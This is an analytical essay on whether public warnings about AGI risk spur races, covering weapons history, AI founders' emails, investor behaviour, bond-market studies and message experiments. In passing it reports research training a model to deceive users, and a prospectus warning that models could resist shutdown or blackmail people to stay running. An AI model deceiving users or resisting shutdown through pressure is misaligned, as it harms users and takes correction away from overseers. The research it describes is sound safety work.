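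The Soviet Union joined the United States in a treaty banning biological weapons and then cheated. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, Leitenberg (2005) dates the violation from 1975, when the Soviets ratified the treaty, and describes a massive secret programme that the West discovered only between 1989 and 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who moved to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

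The American warnings are not to blame for this, because Soviet scientists had worked on germ weapons for decades before 1969, and advances in genetics gave them a new reason to continue. The Soviet programme also does not refute Meselson, who was concerned about countries that had not yet thought of such weapons. Nobody can know how many governments might have started a programme if the United States had kept its own. The Soviet case does show that a country can give up a weapon, explain that the weapon is uncontrollable, and fail to convince a rival of either its sincerity or its reasons.

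Even a ban can suggest that a weapon is worth having. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan inferred from the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement against using chemical and biological weapons, that Western powers thought germ weapons were useful, and this inspired the programme that Japan used in the Second World War. They mention the case in only half a sentence, so the claim needs checking. If Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 sent a similar signal, William Cohen sent a much stronger one in 1997, when he held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could kill a large number of people.

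### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere and destroy harvests. They called this nuclear winter. Sagan concluded that a country that launched a large surprise attack might ruin itself even if the victim never fired back.

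Both superpowers' leaders already knew that the enemy's missiles could destroy their countries in a nuclear war. The new claim was that an attacker's own weapons might be enough to destroy its country. In February 1985 Ronald Reagan told the *New York Times* that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could have no winner, and he compared its effects to volcanic eruptions that had once brought snow in July. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader the following month, said in a 2000 interview that the scientists' models had been a great stimulus to act. The two men signed a treaty in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles.

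There are good reasons not to take these statements at face value. Gorbachev was looking back after fifteen years, and he credited science and conscience with his decisions without mentioning the Soviet economy, which could not support the arms race. The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant had also frightened him. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before he heard of nuclear winter. The warning was also losing some of its authority while the leaders negotiated, because by 1986 other American climate scientists were reporting much milder cooling. Later studies, however, have revived some of the more severe estimates.

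Some listeners also treated nuclear winter as a reason to build more. The Pentagon told Congress in March 1985 that nuclear winter was possible but that the prospect supported existing policies, including Reagan's plan for a missile shield. If any large nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone, a system to stop missiles looked more valuable. Aschenbrenner's case for a lead in AI has the same structure, since he accepts the danger and treats it as an argument for the project he favours.

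### Obedient weapons and returning harms

Al-Zawahiri heard about a weapon that its owner could control. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so spores released in Washington would not have threatened anyone in Kandahar. The scientists of 1949 also mostly described a controllable weapon. They mentioned that radioactivity from a few very large bombs might have global effects, but they mainly objected to what the bomb would do to other people, and that objection carries little weight with an official who expects the enemy to build one. In both cases, the listeners wanted the weapon or went on to build it.

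Nuclear winter would also harm the country that launched the attack, and of the four warnings, it is the only one that leaders of both superpowers later said had impressed them. This fits the idea that a warning discourages competition when it implies that the listener would gain nothing by winning.

The Soviet germ programme doesn't fit as well. According to Alibek, it produced smallpox, which is highly contagious and could have spread back to Soviet cities. Its directors presumably trusted vaccines and distance to protect their own side, as a developer racing to build AGI might trust its engineers to keep control of it.

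An earlier episode comes closer to a loss-of-control warning. Teller's first rough equations for the hydrogen bomb suggested that it might set off a runaway reaction in the light elements of the Earth's crust. Galison and Bernstein report that by the summer of 1942 better calculations had removed the worry, and the work continued. The scientists could settle the question by calculation before they built anything. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AGI, so optimists and pessimists can each keep their existing views.

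Four cases can't establish a rule. Al-Zawahiri's message is famous because it fits the theory of attention hazards, while anyone who lost interest in germ weapons after hearing a warning had no reason to record it. The listeners also differed in too many ways, since one was a terrorist group looking for a method and the others were states that already had large arsenals. In the case that favours warning about harms that would return to the attacker, Reagan and Gorbachev were deciding how many weapons to keep, not whether to acquire a new one, and threats of retaliation had restrained both countries for decades. A government considering AGI is closer to Truman's position.

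A weapon is also a poor model of an agent. Nuclear winter happens only if somebody starts a war, so a government can fully believe the warning and keep its missiles without ever firing them. A misaligned AGI might cause a catastrophe without any decision to attack, so a government that believed the warning would have a reason not to build it at all. The weapons cases may therefore understate how much a convincing loss-of-control warning could restrain governments. They probably also understate the temptation to build AGI, because it has foreseeable nonmilitary uses. The committee of 1949 wanted the American public to know that the hydrogen bomb had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications".

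## Founders and investors who heard an opportunity

AGI could make its builders rich as well as powerful, whereas nobody expected to make money from the hydrogen bomb. Private citizens can also start building AGI without waiting for a president to decide. Some of the people who started had already heard the warnings about existential risk, and biographies and a lawsuit have made part of their reasoning public.

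A warning could have contributed to a founder's decision to build AGI by showing how much there was to gain from it, or by persuading the founder that somebody careful had to build it before somebody careless did. Or the founder may have wanted to build AGI anyway and used the warning as a respectable reason.

### DeepMind and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, is among the most pessimistic of those who warn about AGI, but he began as an enthusiast. Hagey writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an excerpt from *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman, that he at first wanted to speed up "the singularity", when machines overtake people and progress becomes explosive. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, later turned to "friendly AI", AI that would reliably be good for people. Hagey reports that he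 inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel became an early investor, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Anyone Yudkowsky inspired while he was still an enthusiast was responding to his encouragement, so their work doesn't support the occasional claim that his warnings started the race he feared. Even after he changed his mind, his institute was one of the few places where people discussed AGI as a serious prospect, so anyone who hoped to build it had a reason to go there. An introduction to an investor shows that the AGI community was small, but not what persuaded the investor.

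Thiel had his own reasons for investing. He had long complained that technology was stagnating, and Hagey traces some of Altman's interest in ambitious science to that complaint. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, offers another explanation. According to Shortform's summary in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a partner at Thiel's venture firm championed DeepMind when most people considered AI a dead end, and Thiel encouraged his partners to make bets that others rejected. On that account, the firm invested because it believed the best returns come from improbable companies, and the danger of AGI had little to do with it.

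DeepMind is decent evidence that talking about AGI helped attract funding, but poor evidence that warning about it did. There is least support here for the idea that warnings helped by revealing how valuable AGI could be, because enthusiasts were already describing that value openly.

### What OpenAI's founders told one another

Altman made the strongest claim about Yudkowsky's influence when he tweeted on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when the idea was far outside mainstream opinion, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

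Altman's tweet is valuable because it is a founder's statement about his own company, but he wrote it more than seven years after the event and had a motive to needle Yudkowsky. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduces the tweet, presents it as a reply to a critic who had more or less blamed Altman for humanity's coming demise. Altman also didn't specify which of Yudkowsky's ideas had mattered. Someone can become interested in AGI because Yudkowsky argued that it was possible, and ignore what he thought would happen next.

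Altman and Elon Musk, who founded OpenAI with several others in 2015, discussed their plans by email at the time. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and through a selection OpenAI published to defend itself, so people with something to prove chose many of the ones we can read. In the first message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit and whose staff would earn the sort of pay they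 could get at a start-up.

Altman had evidently heard some warning, since people think about stopping a technology only if they see something to fear from it. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* points out that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on how a machine might escape human control, and that both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. They had heard the whole argument, unlike Karnofsky's imaginary friend.

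On its face, the email gives a safety reason to build AGI first. In Katzke and Futerman's account, the American government reasons the same way and builds because a rival might. Altman did not ask whether a new laboratory would make Google hurry, although in the race models an extra entrant does most of its harm by making its rivals hurry.

Other messages suggest that the founders worried more about the wrong person controlling AGI than about nobody being able to control it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's fear of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, recalled Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In 2017, when the founders were arguing over a new corporate structure, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that he might himself end up with "unilateral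 absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. In fearing a dictatorship, the founders were assuming that AGI would be powerful and would do what the person controlling it wanted.

It is hard to tell from the emails whether the founders were driven more by wanting AGI for themselves or by wanting to protect the world. Both motives rest on the belief that AGI would give its owner enormous power, and a founder who wants to keep that power from Google has to acquire it.

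Some evidence also suggests that the decision came first. *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* (2025), a blog post that lists statements from Hagey's excerpt, reports that in a 2014 post Altman called AGI the most underappreciated technological shift. In 2015 he and Musk were also discussing an open letter calling for regulation. In an email that The Decoder reproduces, Altman advised waiting until the laboratory was under way and then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. A cynic would say he wanted the safety message to make the launch look good, but he also expected more people to support the letter once it was out, and a call for regulation carries more weight from somebody who would have to obey it.

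Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter in 2021 that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage that OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. In his view, people working on AGI had begun to cooperate, and Musk started a quarrel over who would own it. Yudkowsky believes that nobody can control AGI, so he thinks it makes no difference whether Google or a non-profit builds it, and a second laboratory only brings the disaster closer.

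The same blog post quotes Thiel warning Altman in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe his ideas. If Thiel was even partly right, the warnings had also left OpenAI with employees who wanted to slow it down. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2021 because they wanted to put safety first, and they went on to build AI too. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes their belief that leading on safety requires cutting-edge models as well as theory. In 2023 an Anthropic scientist was training a version of Claude to deceive users, to find out which methods could remove the deception.

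Anthropic is the clearest of these cases of a warning supplying a safety reason to build. Its founders also accepted a real constraint by agreeing to hand control of the board to outsiders whose financial gain from the company's success would be limited. It is now less clear how firmly that constraint binds them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's 2026 share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the outsiders.

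Biographers and courts took an interest in all of these people because they built something. There are no court-released emails from people who read Bostrom in 2014 and decided not to start an AI company.

### From essay to hedge fund

Aschenbrenner reached investors more directly. He published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and that year he also started a hedge fund of the same name, with no professional investing experience. His backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the fund managed $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025).

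What followed was spectacular in both directions. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, as IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports. At its peak it had $45 billion, and it was borrowing three or four dollars for every dollar of capital. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, relates how it nearly collapsed in July. Traders had begun to doubt that all the spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, the fund's holdings fell, and its banks demanded more collateral. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of its listed shares at more than 10% below the market price. (Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’* relays lower figures from the *New York Times*, with a peak of about $30 billion and $8 billion left after the sale.)

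Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. These are the latest returns, and they don't include a further fall in AI shares in October. In late November the fund was managing about $10 billion, roughly half of it in Anthropic, according to *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie* (2026).

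Aschenbrenner is still confident. In his November letter to investors, he forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He also called Anthropic "shockingly cheap". His fund's more optimistic projection puts the company's revenue at an annual rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, and the less optimistic one puts it at $420 billion. Analysts expected about $130 billion for 2027, though the figures aren't strictly comparable, because the fund projected the annual rate at the end of the year and the analysts estimated sales for the full year.

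The fund shows that a vivid public account of AGI's power can attract a great deal of money. It is weaker evidence that the danger attracted any of that money, because the essay combined a forecast with a warning, and a fund can invest based on the forecast alone. The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness* describes a portfolio built around chips, cloud computing and electricity, with a stake in Anthropic. A company that sells memory chips gets paid when somebody builds a data centre, long before anyone finds out whether an AGI can be controlled. The government in the one-actor example gains nothing from building AGI unless control succeeds, but an investor can make most of the profit before then, so the chance of control hardly affects the decision to invest.

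### A pitch and a prospectus

In April 2023, *TechCrunch* reported on Anthropic's early pitch to investors. The company expected its future models to begin automating large parts of the economy, and it believed that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This is a commercial version of the decisive strategic advantage. A few months later, Anthropic's staff told *Vox* that they had to build at the frontier for the sake of safety. The two accounts are compatible, since both depend on the models being very powerful, but an investor who heard only the pitch had a reason to move quickly without any reason to be concerned about the risks.

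The prediction has not come true so far. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. If so, Anthropic's rivals could still catch it.

That statement comes from the S-1, the document an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would phrase "we might cause the end of civilization" as a risk to shareholders. In the filing, which came out on 26 October, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) singled out that phrase from the more usual warnings. The filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX's filing a few months earlier devoted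 only 38, as Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors its models could resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation. It also warned that models that build other models might pass on hard-to-find flaws, and that new versions might arrive too quickly to test properly. Wharton professor David Hsu said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

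Elsewhere, the filing uses both the power and the danger of AI as part of its sales pitch. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that building AI meant harnessing cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". They said Anthropic was founded in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. An investor can read this as a warning, a boast or a reason to prefer Anthropic to its rivals. The filing also lists recursive self-improvement among the risks, while Mowshowitz considers it the core of the business plan.

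The warnings evidently did not deter buyers. The shares went on sale at $83 on 19 November and opened at $111.50. They fell to $73.85 within a week, then recovered to $91.88. Nobody can tell from these prices whether the buyers had weighed the risk of extinction and accepted it, dismissed it as legal caution, or not read the warnings.

### Why extinction drops out of a portfolio

Even an investor who fully believed the warnings might still buy. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain part of the reason in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of bond markets. Nobody values a payment that would arrive after human extinction, so the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in the futures where money still matters.

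Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor can buy either a share in an AI company or a government bond. The share will be worth 200 if AI succeeds and 50 if it disappoints, while the bond will be worth 100 either way.

| What the investor believes | Average value of the share | Average value of the bond | Share relative to bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning: 50% success, 50% disappointment | 125 | 100 | 1.25 |
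| After it: 50% success, 20% disappointment, 30% extinction | 110 | 70 | 1.57 |

The warning has made both assets worse, because there is now a 30% chance that nobody will be alive to spend the proceeds. But it has also made the investor think disappointment is less likely, and disappointment is the only outcome in which the share does worse than the bond. An investor who ignores differences in risk therefore has a stronger reason to choose the share. They might save less and spend sooner, but what they do save should go into AI.

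The size of the catastrophe cancels out for investors much as it does in Tan's race model. A single investor has an even better excuse than Tan's states, since one share purchase barely changes the risk of extinction. An investor could still refuse on moral grounds, as some people refuse to own tobacco companies. The warning could also put investors off by making regulation seem likely, which would lower the value of their shares even without a catastrophe. A warning that governments might soon act on would probably deter more investors than one about extinction.

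### What bond yields reveal

Economists have tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from bond yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when investors bid up the price. If investors came to expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to cause human extinction, they would have less reason to save for the future, so they would want fewer bonds and yields would rise. Greater uncertainty about the future would lower yields, because nervous people save more.

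Andrews and Farboodi compared US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They had also found a fall in a 2025 version of the paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024.

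They then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to divide the releases into two groups. For 17 releases, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the release date, and for the other 13 it moved further away. Yields fell mainly around the releases in the first group. Investors therefore seem to have responded to news about AI's progress, though the statistical support is moderate. To see how often chance would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates. After they corrected for the number of bonds tested, the probability was about 4% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and about 13% for a window of 30.

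Yields fell, which is hard to explain by fear of extinction, since that fear should have pushed them up. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall around the average release means either that investors expect slower growth in consumption or that they think an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) is less likely, by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. It would be odd if the releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner had also made investors think an extreme outcome less likely.

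Other explanations don't require investors to change their minds about extreme outcomes. AI might shift wealth towards heavy savers, who would buy more bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI makes U.S. government debt look safer, perhaps because a richer country would pay more tax. Andrews and Farboodi concede that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

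Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares bond yields around the releases of closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. Investors may expect open models to spread growth more widely, or they may think them more dangerous. Expectations of growth and of extinction both raise yields, so bond prices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

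These studies also test releases rather than warnings. When a company releases a model, investors see a working product, its prices and a hint about the company's future profits. To measure the effect of a warning, a researcher would need days when someone credible warned about AGI and nothing else happened to AI companies, and would have to compare AI shares with bonds as well as track yields. Such days are rare because the people best placed to issue a warning usually run companies that are also releasing models.

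### The charge that doom is marketing

Critics have since directed Calo's complaint that doomsaying is great marketing at specific companies and people. Some say that talk of doom impresses customers and investors. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that existential risk has been an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic because it distinguishes the company as the safety-conscious one. Others think the audience is the government. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would hurt open AI research. Two years later, David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) records the view that Amodei is a "doomer" who wants to shut out the competition.

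These accusations don't fit together well. A company that wants to keep competitors out should not want investors excited about AGI in general, because that excitement would also help its rivals raise money. Altman was aware of such effects. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, he argued that a release would discourage others from releasing equally powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Someone who thinks like that might well use safety to burden competitors, but he would be careless to tell their backers how valuable AGI could be.

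Amodei replies that he means his warnings. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that people could already check some of his claims, and that others would depend on the future. Sincerity is hard to prove by assertion, and people with nothing to sell are better witnesses. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". His resignation makes it hard to dismiss that warning as advertising for the company. But Coxon had joined earlier the same year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, so the reputation does help the company recruit. He was attracted by the promise of care rather than the idea of a machine that could overpower humanity.

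The prospectus is a better test because it is written for people deciding whether to invest. If Anthropic believed that warnings of doom sold shares, it had good reason to put them near the front. But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger "quite a lot". In his reading, it mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business.

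*The State of AI* draws a different lesson from the same filing, arguing that a warning becomes more credible when managers make it under legal liability. This is only partly true, because a company gets into more trouble for hiding a risk than for listing one that never materialises, so lawyers tend to include everything. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik's *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) is just as sceptical about the filing's hopeful parts. He found the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times, alongside an admission that Anthropic could not assure anyone of achieving it.

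A warning can also work as marketing unintentionally, but the critics' evidence is mostly about intentions. To show an effect, someone would have to find investors who put in more money, or customers who paid more, because a company had told them its product might be catastrophic. None of the named critics has identified such an investor or customer.

### Following the revenue

By 2026 Anthropic's revenue gave investors a simpler reason to invest. It was running at $1.4 billion a year in March 2025, $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to *Big Technology*. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. By the end of September the year's total was about $33 billion, so the third quarter brought in slightly more than the first two combined.

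Anthropic's value grew at a pace comparable to its revenue. In mid-2025, investors valued the company at $61 billion, about 14 times its annualized revenue of nearly $4.5 billion. In October 2026, estimates of its stock market value ranged from just over $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Third-quarter sales, annualized, were about $67 billion, so the lower estimate was about 15 times revenue. An investor who had never heard of existential risk could have reached roughly that estimate by applying the mid-2025 multiple to the new sales.

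The timing of the losses also fits the idea that investors heard an opportunity in the warnings. AI shares fell in July and October 2026 because traders doubted the returns on infrastructure and thought the shares were overpriced. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Two months later, investors bid up his company's shares on their first day of trading.

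But revenue doesn't explain everything investors have paid for. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of sales at the third-quarter rate. Nobody would commit to that much without expecting AI to become far more valuable than it is now. That expectation may come from the growth curve, from using the product, or from people who keep saying that AGI is close and might overpower everyone. An outsider can't tell from the share price which of these sources produced it.

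Revenue does least to explain the early investments. DeepMind had no significant product when Thiel's firm backed it, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with nothing to sell. When Anthropic made its 2023 pitch, its first Claude model had only just gone on sale. Those backers were acting on a belief about the future, and for years the people who argued most seriously that AGI was possible often also argued that it was dangerous.

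## What the public hears: surveys and message experiments

An experiment can show whether a warning changed anyone's mind, which a share price cannot. Researchers randomly choose which participants see the warning, then compare what those people want with what the other participants want.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the experiment most relevant to whether warnings encourage racing. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans for them in 2018, and GovAI (2019), an AI governance research centre, published the results the following January. The experiment is best read as historical evidence because it took place four years before ChatGPT and concerned military AI rather than AGI.

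### A warning about the race itself

Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China, in areas such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. About a quarter of them read nothing else. The rest also read one of three short news articles, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes:

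- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An arms-race article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

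Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so it doesn't fall behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Article | Agree: invest more | Disagree: invest more | Agree: cooperate | Disagree: cooperate |
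|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| Arms race | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

Zhang and Dafoe found that the articles barely changed anyone's preferences, except that the arms-race article reduced agreement with the investment statement "by 27%".

The 27% appears to be the fall in an average score, not a fall of 27 percentage points. In the answers in GovAI's *Appendix B*, from which the table comes, the share who agreed fell by about three percentage points and the share who disagreed rose by six. Zhang and Dafoe counted strong agreement as 2 and strong disagreement as −2, and GovAI's *Appendix A* explains that they gave people who didn't know the average for the whole sample. Scored that way, respondents who read no article averaged about 0.61 and those who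 read the arms-race article about 0.45, which is 27% lower. However, the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers had been scored from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. Zhang and Dafoe give a fairer description in GovAI's *Executive summary*, where they write that information about the risks of a race "slightly decreases" support.

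The effect may also be partly due to chance. A rough calculation from the published answers suggests that a single comparison would produce a difference this large by chance about 1.5% of the time. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons (three articles and two statements), so the probability of at least one such result by chance was closer to 9%. The common-humanity article contained the same warning about war but, oddly, had no visible effect on support for investment. Perhaps Musk was a more persuasive messenger than Hawking, or the appeal to humanity softened the threat.

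If the effect is real, it is evidence against the fear that warnings encourage racing. There is little sign here that the warning made some readers more cautious and others keener, which could have left the average unchanged. Among readers of the arms-race article, 18% strongly agreed with the investment statement, compared with 23% of people who read no article, and both kinds of disagreement were more common among the article's readers.

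But unlike most warnings about AGI, this one described a war that racing might cause rather than a machine too powerful for anyone to control. It also included the point that the readers' own country adds to the danger by rushing, which matters a good deal in the race models but which most AGI warnings barely mention.

The nationalist article didn't make people keener to invest either. This offers some reassurance about Karnofsky's worry that the competition frame prevails by default, but every respondent had already read that China was investing billions, so the article may have added little.

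Many respondents didn't see a choice between investing and cooperating. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a slightly stronger negative correlation, −0.12, for readers of the arms-race article, so that article may have made the conflict between the policies a little clearer. (GovAI also reports that 29% of people who favoured cooperation favoured investment too. This is hard to square with the near-zero correlation, because almost half of all respondents favoured investment.)

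Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is close to AGI and means machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Some 31% of respondents supported developing it and 27% opposed it, while 34% expected it to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". People who expected a worse outcome were much less likely to support development (the correlation between the two answers was 0.69). But respondents were judging whether anyone should build such machines, so someone who opposed building them might still have wanted the United States to do it first if China was going to.

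### What doom stories change

Later experiments used warnings much closer to the Center for AI Safety's statement. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these, three studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The studies had a different purpose, which was to test critics' common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.

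Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five news headlines, with short opening texts, about existential risk. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. These changes are modest, though somewhat larger than the sixth-of-a-point change in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, which also used five possible answers. A rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted participants from AI's immediate harms. Participants considered AI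 more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

A rise in AI's perceived capability could be good or bad news for someone who fears a race, depending on whether people also think a catastrophe is likely. People who see AI as more capable but don't expect a catastrophe are in much the same position as Karnofsky's imaginary friend.

Hoes and Gilardi came close to separating the two beliefs. In their first study, they asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. That wording mixes the two, so they later added separate questions about likelihood and impact. The article estimates how much the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe, but gives no matching estimate for the perceived likelihood of catastrophe. In the second study, they also asked how powerful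 people thought AI was, but the article doesn't report how the headlines affected the answers. Their data are public, so another researcher may be able to estimate that effect without recruiting new participants.

There is weak evidence that the headlines also made AI seem more powerful in general. In the first study, people who read about extinction rated AI 0.18 points higher on its capability to cause immediate harms. In the third study, this effect was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

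Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", changes what people believe about it. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States and found that such language made little or no difference. To check that one sitting could change opinions at all, they had a separate group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One excerpt included the warning that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Palm and colleagues had already found in 2025 that stressing risk can shape how people see AI.

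It could. Readers of the packet came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues express the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and the answers about testing were 37 times more probable. (A large Bayes factor means strong evidence of a change, not necessarily a large change.)

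Losing confidence in safety testing is similar to lowering *q*, the chance of control in the one-actor example, so the packet may have conveyed something about control as well as power. But the evidence is weaker than the Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read. If the later questions drew more pessimistic answers, measured confidence would have fallen even if nobody's opinion had changed. This problem largely cancels out in the main comparison, because every group answered the same two sets of questions, but for this finding Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with their earlier ones.

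The same difficulty affects the questions about losing control of AI, where the result was inconclusive. This is a little surprising, since the packet was about catastrophe, but 97 people is a small group.

Hou and colleagues also asked whether AI would match or replace human doctors, teachers and other experts, and whether people would prefer that it did. Taken together, the answers suggested that the packet had changed little or nothing. This is weak evidence against the idea that a frightening text makes AI look more impressive. But the combined measure mixes what people think AI will be able to do with what they want it to do, and beliefs about medical care are very different from beliefs about national power.

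Field found that short texts barely changed respondents' views, but most respondents knew machine learning well and probably already had opinions about AI risk. Hou and colleagues gave people three articles and excluded anyone who scored badly on a comprehension test.

### Warnings that move people to act

Someone can believe a warning and do nothing about it. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

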